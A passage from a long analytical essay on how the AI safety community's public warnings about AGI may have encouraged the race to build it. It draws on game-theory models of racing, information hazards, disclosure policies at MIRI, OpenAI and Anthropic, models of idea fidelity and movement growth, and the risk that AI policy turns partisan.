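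Public outreach bears some of the blame too. The Summit sold tickets, a bestseller reaches ambitious strangers, and investors who read Musk's front-page warnings about demons also learned that famous men thought AI was going to be very powerful. But the public might also have helped counter the weakest part of Altman's reasoning, his near certainty that nobody could stop AI. Hardly anyone had tried to find out whether voters would support a law to slow it. Restrictions on a technology usually need public support, and a community that avoided the public had little to answer him with.

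### Too much blame, or too little

Defenders of the community say the technology was coming anyway, which is also how they defend the safety researchers who took jobs at the companies. Some even count the result as a success. Without the warnings, they say, AGI might have come from a hedge fund or a technology giant whose leaders had never thought about safety, and it is better to have companies whose founders at least worried about extinction. This is a serious argument about the kind of people in charge, but a weaker one about speed, because a company run by worried people still adds to the competition, and the worried people at OpenAI and Anthropic did not trust one another enough to slow down together.

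Alexander wrote that the optimists were relying on the companies that hurried now to behave responsibly when the stakes rose, and to use their lead for safety work when they could be selling lucrative products. They were also relying on governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. One researcher told him that speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

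Others think the community has received too little blame. Below Akash's link to Alexander's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that, uncertainties aside, "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". As evidence that the race was spreading, the commenter cited a Peking University professor who had just told a Chinese Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to AGI. The commenter blamed ChatGPT for making the investment look worthwhile. On this account, the community started a long chain of events that also depended on many other people's decisions.

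In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj describes what people from the movement did inside AI companies. Some of them worked out early that language models improve predictably with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. At OpenAI, according to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for a single model, while many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. henryaj compares this with Leo Szilard, who tried to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret and pushed for a bomb only when he thought the Germans were building one. henryaj suggests that nobody else was clearly racing to build AI when the people worried about it began, but admits that all this might have happened anyway.

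*What just happened?*, by a former sympathizer, makes the harshest version of this criticism. It argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of "alignment research" until it helped make AI more capable. The writer found that hardly anyone had discussed the problem before ChatGPT, and had personally strongly downvoted one of the few posts that did, probably for fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. If others voted the same way, the wish to stay on good terms with the companies had made it harder to criticize them on the community's own forum, let alone in public.

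In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI co-founders Musk and Altman backed him (Ingham, 2026, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*). All three were still running companies that competed to build AI.

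## Attention hazards: the danger of advertising how powerful AGI would be

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic at least worried about what they were building. Some people in the AI safety community feared that public warnings would also reach governments, armies and criminals who would see only an opportunity. This fear could make sense even though anyone could buy *Superintelligence*. Three years before that book came out, Bostrom had explained how publicity for an idea that is already public can still do harm.

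### Known but unnoticed

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. For example, physicists who learn that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and sometimes just knowing that somebody else has succeeded helps them. An attention hazard exists when "the mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public.

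Publicity can help even enemies who already have access to the facts, because they can't investigate every way of doing harm and have to choose among them. If a government's advisers talk constantly about defending against viruses and hardly mention explosives or chemical weapons, a hostile state can guess which weapon they fear most and investigate that one first, even though the advisers have revealed no secrets. The better the advisers are at finding the country's real weaknesses, the more their discussions help its enemies.

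The early warnings about AI, such as the story of the paperclip factory, contained no methods for building a superintelligence. But a general who had ignored AGI, along with dozens of other speculative technologies, might read the story and decide to look into AGI first.

Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable, so the attention hazard is a reason to avoid conspicuous secrecy about AGI as well as publicity. Bostrom's paper gave the community a name for its fear but no evidence that the fear was justified. He did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. He accepted that thinking about existential risk might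 do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that it did not.

### Two messages in one warning

Anyone warning about the danger of AGI has to say that it would be very powerful, because a weak machine could not threaten humanity. Listeners can easily accept that claim and ignore the danger. When Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, he was asking people to be careful, but a defence minister could conclude that something better than nuclear weapons was coming and that another country might get it first.

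Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a small game to ask when a race makes sense, and the same game can show what each message does to a listener. Two sides each decide whether to build AGI, and building costs 1 unit. If only one side builds, it takes 10 units from the other. If both build, neither takes anything. But if anyone builds, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both sides 10 units, including a side that stayed out. Each side can then expect the following on average:

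| | The other side builds | The other side stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Stay out** | −10 | 0 |

If the other side stays out, a side that builds loses 1 for certain, then loses another 10 with probability *p* or gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected payoff is −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*. Staying out is worth 0, so building is better only if *p* is below 0.45.

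If the other side builds, a side that stays out loses 10, either in the catastrophe or to the winner. A side that also builds loses 1 for building and another 10 only if there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −1 − 10*p*. That is better than −10 as long as *p* is below 0.9.

Each side therefore always builds if *p* is below 0.45, copies the other side if *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never builds if *p* is above 0.9. These thresholds follow from Grace's numbers but are not in her essay, which works out only the case where *p* is 0.5. In that case, building alone is worth −1, and two sides that trust each other will both stay out. If one expects the other to build, it will build too, because −6 is better than −10.

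An official who thinks AGI is a fantasy has no reason to spend anything on it. If a warning convinces the official only that AGI is powerful, *p* is 0 and building alone is worth 9 units, so the official becomes a competitor. If the official also believes in the danger, the result depends on how great they think it is. An official who accepted the median of 5 per cent from Grace's 2016 survey would expect 8 units from building alone, and would still build. In this game, a warning deters a selfish official only if it convinces them that the danger is much greater than most experts thought.

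Grace made up the sizes of the losses, and says that extinction would not really be ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If a catastrophe were a loss of 100 units, building alone would be worth 9 − 110*p*, and the lower threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. The upper threshold would stay at 90 per cent, because a side that stays out suffers the catastrophe just as much as a side that builds. So once a government is sure that its rival is building AGI, telling it that the catastrophe would be even worse than it thought gives it no new reason to stop. Showing it that the rival isn't building might be more useful.

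The game also makes racing look more sensible than it may be, because it assumes that a second builder adds no danger and that nobody can spend money on safety. In Grace's more complicated model, each side can divide its effort between speed and safety, and one side's safety work partly protects the other. In one of her examples, an unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even though the rival puts all its effort into speed, the best choice is to put all of one's own into safety and let the rival win, because half of that safety work carries over to the rival's AGI. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but she thinks they are better than the intuition that everyone has to race.

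How a listener responds to a warning thus depends on which message they believe, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what they believe about rivals. Speakers have little control over these beliefs, whether they appear on television or brief a minister in private.

### What MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic held back

Several organizations restricted what they released. On 22 November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organization unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI was trying to understand how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal, and it feared that this understanding might also help people build one.

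MIRI gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the invention of machine learning, although the people who developed it weren't trying to classify images. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. Its researchers had also noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. MIRI expected its nondisclosure policy to make it substantially harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

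In Bostrom's terms, MIRI was worried about idea hazards. It openly said that AGI was dangerous and explained why at length in the announcement. MIRI also wrote there that by alignment research "we really genuinely don't mean outreach", but its stated reason was that many others were already doing outreach and MIRI was better at research. It did not say that talking to the public might attract military interest in AGI.

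On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. At first it released only a much smaller version. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It called withholding the full model an experiment, and in May it explained that a staged release would give people time to study each version before the next came out. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a program learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 345 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

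Other groups built similar models despite the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Either the staged release had helped or the model was never very dangerous, though OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

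The GPT-2 announcement was a strange way to avoid attention. OpenAI published impressive samples, described how it had made the model, said that some researchers could reproduce it, and invited job applications. Bostrom's point about *Spycatcher* applies, since a company that says its program is too risky to release is also saying that the program is very good. But OpenAI wanted a public debate about when researchers should publish, which required publicity. Its stated worry was about spammers and propagandists, who would have needed the model itself, not about governments finding out about AGI.

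Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 comes closest to what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic also said that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating the most advanced abilities, even without publishing anything. A demonstration can convince competitors that a chatbot is worth building, even though it doesn't show them how to build one, and ChatGPT gave everyone such a demonstration in November 2022.

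These announcements concern research results and products, which an organization can keep private. None describes a decision to say less in public about the danger of AGI. People who decided not to write an article or give an interview had no reason to announce it, so worry about attention hazards may have kept more people quiet than the documents show. The documents show that organizations could keep their methods private and still talk openly about the risk.

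### The first governments to hear

If public warnings were likely to make a government want AGI, the headlines about warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates in 2014 and 2015 should have done so. But the White House report of October 2016 set AGI aside as too distant. Officials had heard that AGI could be both powerful and dangerous, but neither claim led them to act.

Five years later, American officials were keen to win at AI for other reasons. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government on AI and defence, published its strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era" in its *Final Report*. This was more than a year before ChatGPT and two years before the extinction statement of 2023. The report was about AI in general, which already had obvious military uses, so warnings about superintelligence are not needed to explain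 it.

### "Situational Awareness"

Two calls for a government AGI project in 2024 are a better test of the fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the first, a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness", on 4 June. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control a superintelligence, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, but noted how much of it was speculation. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that its prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

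In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues that superintelligence will be a decisive military technology and that a lead of a few months could settle a war. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls the project the only sane option. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he both expects a new Manhattan Project and calls for one.

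Aschenbrenner had heard that AGI was dangerous. Grace thanks him in her essay's acknowledgements for "discussion and/or encouragement", and a footnote quotes his advice to be sceptical of radical schemes for steering the far future. Safety is one of his main arguments for the project. He does not trust start-ups to control billions of superintelligent agents, and he wants the United States to have a large enough lead to spend some of it on solving safety problems. In Grace's game, he resembles a player who believes in the catastrophe but is sure that the other side will build, and who therefore keeps building until *p* reaches 0.9.

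The essay came out of the AI safety community, but not out of its public outreach. Its author learned about the danger as a specialist among specialists, and OpenAI employed him to work on it. Even someone who strictly followed the quiet approach would have been happy to explain AGI to him.

He does give publicity a small part in his forecast. He writes that in 2023 AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits, and that a couple more such years would widen the range of acceptable views much further. That is almost a description of an attention hazard. But 2023 brought ChatGPT's rapid spread as well as the warnings, and he expects new abilities, huge revenues and frightening demonstrations to do most to change minds in Washington. His own history of the atomic bomb also suggests that warnings alone do not move governments very fast. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed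 a letter that Leo Szilard had drafted to the US president, and Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research after months of waiting. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, when scientists had much better evidence that a bomb would work.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, released its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It calls for long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a defence rating that would give the project national priority. The recommendation does not mention safety. All 12 commissioners, who came from both parties, voted to approve the report.

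Their stated reason was China. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's full report runs to nearly 800 pages, but it hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation and gives no evidence for Helberg's claim. In Grace's game, the most important question is whether that claim is true. If it is false, a country that accepts a high chance of catastrophe should stay out of the race and try to keep its rival out too.

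Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said in an Axios interview (2025) that he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. When the interviewer asked whether he had considered that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He granted that people would have to confront risks "along the way". His colleague Randall Schriver said he would be more concerned if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

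Kuiken's answer is very close to what the community feared. Asked whether anyone could control AGI, he talked about which government should own it. But he already knew about the danger and didn't dispute it. He thought China was the bigger problem. Two years earlier, Grace had complained that people find it easier to believe in a race than in any alternative, even when the incentives don't support it. She pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

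Bostrom's paper contains another argument the commission could have used. A country that leads in military technology can end up worse off by hurrying, because its discoveries leak and both sides then get more destructive weapons sooner. For example, a country with far better conventional forces than its enemies might be wise not to invent the fission bomb long before they could. Whether this applies to AI depends on how large the American lead was and how fast discoveries leaked.

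Neither Helberg nor Kuiken mentioned an AI safety organization, a popular book or a public warning as a reason for the proposal. Such sources could still have influenced it, since the commission heard 59 witnesses and received classified briefings, and people seldom remember where they first came across an idea. Kuiken said he was thinking about AGI in particular because it seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", and he planned to use contracts with the companies that were headed there. Warnings had helped to create one of the most important of those companies, OpenAI, mainly by reaching a few rich men in private. If the warnings contributed to the commission's proposal, they most likely did so by helping to create OpenAI.

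In 2013 Karnofsky told Yudkowsky, who doubted it, that powerful people would readily back a cause once someone said it had military implications. He was right, but the cause they backed was building AGI. None of the 12 commissioners was worried enough about losing control of AGI to vote against the report.

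## Fear that the message would be garbled

The commissioners had understood the claim that AGI would be powerful, but the AI safety community also worried about people who would hear a garbled version of the argument from a headline or a friend and so never hear the real one. The community took much of its vocabulary for this worry from effective altruism, whose founders had seen newspapers distort their ideas almost beyond recognition.

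### The fidelity model

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) uses "fidelity" to mean how much of an idea's detail and nuance survives being passed on. It begins with the party game in which players whisper a message along a line and the message comes out changed. The players would change less of the message if they wrote it down, and nothing if they forwarded it by email.

Kerry Vaughan worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had found that its ideas were distorted for a different reason. Journalists understood the ideas well enough, but there were many of them and they depended on one another, and a short article had no room for the qualifications. Readers came away with similar but wrong ideas, such as the belief that effective altruists support only what has been tested in randomized trials.

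Vaughan's main example was earning to give, the advice that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. Whether this is good advice for someone depends on things like who would otherwise do the charity job and what skills the person would gain. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote a 15-page paper about it for a philosophy journal, and a colleague wrote a 100-page thesis. They and others explained it to reporters, whose articles had headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." and "Forget your dreams. Earn to Give." Vaughan accepted that these articles probably reached far more people than the paper, and that MacAskill had expected some distortion.

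The model judges a channel by four things:

- **Breadth:** how many ideas a speaker can cover.
- **Depth:** how much nuance the speaker can add.
- **Environment:** whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds.
- **Feedback:** whether the speaker can find out what people have misunderstood and adjust.

A political quarrel on Twitter fails on all four criteria, while a long private conversation does well on all four. The Centre once made mass media a key focus, but later turned to books, podcasts, conferences and local groups, and took more interest in academic credibility.

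Vaughan had good evidence that the headlines were crude, but much less evidence that they did harm. The article does not estimate how many readers the Wall Street stories put off, or how many became curious and read the longer explanations.

### How far people applied it to AI

Vaughan's article never mentions AI, so it does not show that the Centre had a policy on AI risk, but people who worked on AI risk gave similar reasons for caution. According to *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a guide for newcomers, the community was wary of outreach because it might give a bad impression of the subject and attract "badly aimed mass attention". Kross (2024), in *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, quotes a stronger version of this concern from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah thought mass outreach might slow AI down only by creating "a mass delusion of incorrect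 beliefs that implies that AGI is risky", and guessed that it would do more harm than good. Shah took the risk seriously but expected the public to fear AI for the wrong reasons.

Some people applied the same standard to expert audiences. In 2022, organizers offered $20,000 in prizes for paragraphs and one-liners that would convince officials, technology executives or AI researchers that AI risk was real. One LessWrong reader complained that the contest rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true, and paid for only one side of the case.

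Vaughan later thought the article had overlooked that some misunderstandings do more harm than others. Giving to effective charities seemed safe to promote widely, because the idea was close to what people already believed and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular trouble. The argument for AI risk is far from what people already believe, because it has so many unfamiliar steps. Earlier attempts to spread it had a mixed record in 2017, with a great deal of ridicule but also an open letter and a new research field.

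### Awareness and inclination

Vaughan used an older model to explain why it might not work to spread a garbled message and correct it later. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes people's relation to a movement by their awareness, which is how much they know about it, and their inclination, which is how favourably they feel towards it or would feel if they knew more. Publicity, such as a stunt that gets into the news, raises awareness. What Cotton-Barratt calls advocacy reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

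Whether to seek publicity depends on where the movement is heading. If almost everyone who learns about the cause will come to agree with it, as with taking lead out of consumer products, publicity is better because it speeds this up. If everyone will eventually know about the cause and many will still oppose it, as with abortion, the movement's final size depends on how favorably people are inclined toward the cause, and careless publicity can make the movement permanently smaller.

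Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will level off at a million. A controversial project would bring in 300 people at once but put off 1 per cent of everyone who might have joined. The project looks worthwhile at the movement's present size, where 1 per cent is 100 people, but at its final size 1 per cent is 10,000. The 300 recruits would bring growth forward by a month, gaining roughly 80,000 years of members' work, but the movement would lose 200,000 years of work from the 10,000 missing members over the two decades after growth stops.

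The model holds only if a bad first impression lasts. LessWrong writers called this "idea inoculation", a term that social scientists already used. Just as a vaccine uses a weak form of a disease to prepare the body to resist it, a weak version of an argument can make listeners resist the strong one, because they think they have already heard it.

Some invented numbers illustrate what this could mean for AI risk. Suppose a good, long explanation persuades 5 per cent of people if it is the first thing they hear about the subject. A television item that gets the argument half wrong persuades 1 per cent of its million viewers, and a good explanation afterwards persuades only 2 per cent of the rest. If all the viewers would eventually have come across the good explanation, there would be 50,000 supporters without the item and 29,800 with it. If only one in ten would have, there would be 5,000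 without it and 11,980 with it. The number of supporters is the same with or without the item when about a third of the viewers would have come across the good explanation.

Staying off television therefore makes sense if someone plans to reach the same people properly later. The community had such plans for AI researchers but hardly any for the general public.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged the model's limits, and wrote that a set of rough estimates for effective altruism was "basically pulled out of my head". The model ignores forgetting, although viewers who forget a bad television item are not inoculated by it. It also assumes that movements grow mainly through their own members. If people learn about a cause for an outside reason, such as the spread of a new technology, recruiting more members early matters much less in the long run. ChatGPT was such a reason, and it reduced the value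 of any supporters that publicity might have won in 2016, but a bad reputation from that time could still have done harm.

Unlike Vaughan, Cotton-Barratt discussed existential risk directly. He thought a shortage of credible work was limiting attention to it, so the best way to attract more was to do research that clearly helped with the problem. In a 2017 foreword he added that some causes may need only a small community of people who are well placed to contribute. Both points favour the quiet approach. But his example of advocacy, the better kind of outreach, was a persuasive newspaper opinion piece, so the model gives no reason to avoid newspapers altogether.

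The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* takes a narrower approach, concentrating on informing people who are already sympathetic, because the Centre found inclination harder to change than awareness. This is a sensible way to recruit, but it leaves out most voters.

### What people feared the public would hear

The best-known distortion was the conscious robot that turns on its makers, which editors used to illustrate the warnings of 2014 and 2015. People who think Bostrom's argument needs such a robot may decide that software can't be conscious and stop worrying. Yudkowsky was still correcting this mistake in 2023, when he wrote in his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that none of the danger depends on whether AIs are conscious.

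Grace guessed that many people also assume programmers write modern AI systems step by step. If that were true, an AI that did something terrible would have a bug that a programmer could fix. She thought these people might worry more if they knew that training starts from random connections and adjusts them over and over until they work, and that the result is a mystery even to its makers.

A commenter on Kross's post described a newer confusion. Many of the commenter's less technical friends knew AI mainly as a machine for stealing artists' work, and stopped listening at any suggestion that it might exceed human intelligence. The commenter feared that people would confuse the extinction argument with complaints about art theft and biased software, which spread more easily.

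Speakers sometimes simplified the message on purpose. One Effective Altruism Forum user found that mentioning superintelligence to lay people started an argument about whether AI would be "smarter than me". The user instead told them that companies were spending billions on making AI more capable without knowing how to make it respect human values, but admitted that this understated the risk.

Rob Miles, the British YouTuber, dealt with the problem by setting himself a very high standard. According to *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, each video he releases has to be the best on its topic, at least in some way or for some audience. The guide accepts a lower standard for podcasts and a still lower one for talks, and advises beginners to start with small projects and ask people they trust for criticism.

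Miles's channel shows that a mass medium can convey detail. It covers technical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. By March 2024 it had 145,000 subscribers, and its top video had about 600,000 views, according to *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* (2024), a podcast interview. Viewers choose to watch and can leave comments, so the channel does reasonably well on all four of Vaughan's tests.

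But only a few people can meet such a standard, and nobody applies it to those spreading the distortions. The French safety group CeSIA advised on a video about AI risk that has had nearly five million views, about eight times as many as Miles's most popular one. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* suggests that it may have reached more than a tenth of French adults. That estimate seems high, since some viewers must have watched it more than once.

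### Objections to the model

A campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists in using social media argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people were getting the fidelity model wrong. The campaigner agreed that long conversations and books are the best way to explain difficult ideas, but didn't think this meant organizations should stay off social media. People will hear about the ideas there anyway, from opponents and from supporters who half remember them, and an organization that says nothing can't correct the impressions they form. In the campaigner's view, a short, slightly crude post can raise the fidelity of a debate if it replaces something worse.

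The party game is also a poor model of how people learn about public issues. Each player hears the message once, from one person, and cannot check it, whereas newspaper readers hear about climate change hundreds of times from many people and can read further. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites several films that drew attention to an issue and mobilized the public, including *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about climate change. Neither film could include every qualification a specialist would want. But these are famous successes, and films that confused people or had no effect are much easier to forget.

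How much garbling matters also depends on what the speaker wants people to do. Cotton-Barratt and Vaughan wanted recruits who would make difficult choices about charities and careers, which requires knowing the details. Grace, who was considering how to slow AI down, argued that clumsy regulation usually slows many things, and that public dislike has seriously held back genetic engineering although few people understand how it works. Kross proposed a message that needs even less knowledge: if experts disagree about whether an invention could kill everyone, an ordinary person can reasonably ask the companies to wait, because one possible mistake is an unnecessary delay and the other is human extinction.

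Both arguments serve people who want a general slowdown well, but they are less useful to anyone who wants a particular safety rule. A public that worries mainly about robots might be satisfied with a ban on robot soldiers, and politicians could then say they had dealt with AI. Kross also took the danger of garbling seriously and thought campaigners had to get the argument right the first time.

Experts can garble a message too. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* criticizes people, especially in Washington, who describe the danger more mildly than they see it. It argues that this is useless at best, because it doesn't direct attention to the real problems, and can do harm because it "smells fishy". The 2015 open letter fits that description fairly well, and anyone who cares about conveying the message accurately should count its omission of extinction as a serious loss.

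### The belief that companies invented the danger

In 2026 Grace complained on LessWrong that many people believe AI executives made up the threat to human existence to hype their products. Some had told her so condescendingly, as if she had been fooled. This is false as an account of where the idea came from, since Grace was arguing about AI risk with worried people in California in 2009, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. According to openparliament.ca, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

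The dates don't refute more careful versions of this argument. An article in Undark points out that AI companies would benefit if the public focused on distant threats instead of surveillance, lost jobs and energy use, which cost money to fix. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes how Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

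These critics may well be right that some companies benefit from the warnings, but they can be careless about who issued them. AlgorithmWatch attributes the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who only signed it. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly played down the danger, which would be surprising if talk of extinction helped sales. A sceptic could reply that a start-up looking for investors needs the hype more than Apple does.

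Suspicion has even spread to people who want to stop the companies. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, which argues that nobody should build a superintelligence. After watching him in an interview, the blogger at fromjason.xyz wrote that it was impossible to tell where Soares's message ended and big tech's lobbying began. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the book's website, answers the general charge by arguing that executives' motives are not evidence of how smart machines would behave. This is correct, but people who can't judge the technical argument still have to decide whom to trust.

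The fidelity model doesn't help much here, because people can understand the argument and still think someone is using it to sell them something. A longer explanation won't change their minds. Cotton-Barratt's model describes the situation better, as high awareness with low inclination.

The quiet approach didn't prevent this belief, and it may have made it more common. Before 2023, most of the people who worried about AI and had nothing to sell were talking to experts rather than the public. Many people probably first noticed the danger when the heads of AI companies talked about it, and Kross thought that what people hear first tends to shape everything after it. A familiar scientist who had been making the case on television since 2014 would have been harder to dismiss as a salesman.

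There is reason to doubt that this would have made much difference, because the arguments were never secret. Yudkowsky discussed them on Sam Harris's podcast and Bostrom on Joe Rogan's, and Hawking, who had no AI company, made headlines with them in 2014. People who think AI companies invented the danger as hype either missed all this or forgot it. A survey could help by asking people when and from whom they first heard of the danger, and then whether they think companies invented it.

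The community's ties with the companies, which came partly from the strategy of persuading insiders, probably did more to make the story believable than its absence from television did. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and anyone could have found that out even if Yudkowsky had appeared on television regularly for years.

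## Fear that AI risk would become a partisan issue

People can understand the argument about AI risk and still reject it because the other political party supports it. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a deadlock between Democrats and Republicans in Congress could leave much of the industry without binding rules.

### How an opinion becomes a badge

The people voters trust on vaccines, the climate or AI usually share their values. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, describe "cultural cognition", the tendency of people in close-knit groups to judge the evidence on a disputed risk as their peers do. This does no harm while every group's doctors, politicians and broadcasters pass on the same expert advice. It becomes harmful when one party's leaders take up a cause and the other party's leaders attack it. Each voter's opinion then becomes a sign of which side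 the voter is on. Voters can lose friends by changing their opinion, while being wrong about the climate has almost no effect on any one person's own life. The people who reason best are often the most divided, because they are better at defending what their side believes.

Members of Congress who break with their party on a partisan issue risk losing their next primary election, so they have little reason to look at the evidence. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and a treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting, so one party can usually block both. A president can act without Congress, but the next president can undo those actions, which would be a serious weakness in any promise not to build superintelligence.

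### Climate change

AI safety writers often cite climate change as an example of an issue that became partisan. In 1992 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the United Nations treaty on climate change, and in 2008 the Republican candidate, John McCain, still proposed a national limit on emissions. Two years later a bill to set such a limit died in the Senate, and Donald Trump has since withdrawn the country from the Paris climate agreement twice. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) uses climate change to answer people who think a cause as universal as human survival can't become partisan, though the post accepts that not wanting everyone to die polls well with most groups today.

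Publicity alone can't explain why climate policy became partisan in the United States. British audiences also saw Al Gore's documentary, yet in 2008 all the main British parties backed a law with binding emissions targets. American oil and coal companies had spent heavily to oppose such laws. AI companies also have money to spend, so AI policy could become partisan in the same way even if campaigners avoided publicity.

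### Two vaccines

Kahan and Landrum compare two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer. In 2006 American regulators approved Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. Dozens of states considered laws requiring girls to have it before enrolling at school, and all but one rejected them. A few years earlier, states across the country had made the hepatitis B vaccine a school requirement without controversy. While politicians were fighting over Gardasil, more than 90 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds had had the hepatitis B vaccine.

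Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to two decisions by Merck. The company asked for fast-track approval, which limited the vaccine to girls because only women faced a risk serious enough to justify the hurry, and headlines about promiscuity followed. Merck also paid for a nationwide campaign for state laws, led by a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, and gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls. Journalists discovered the payments, and the Texas legislature cancelled the order before anyone received a dose. Without the campaign, state health boards would have considered the vaccine in the usual way, and parents would have heard about it from their children's doctors.

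Two cases can't prove that Merck's decisions caused the split, but experiments support the general idea. People with opposing values moved further apart when researchers gave them the same balanced information about the HPV vaccine. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that signs of a conflict between groups made the division worse, even signs as slight as the appearance of the fictional advocates who presented the arguments.

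This is weaker support for the quiet approach than it first appears. Merck lobbied officials and legislators, partly in secret, rather than trying to start a mass movement, and its plan failed when reporters found out. The hepatitis B vaccine avoided controversy because health boards already had the legal power to require vaccines. No American body had similar power to require safety tests of AI models, so advocates needed a new law or a presidential order, and politicians would fight over either one.

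### When people applied the argument to AI

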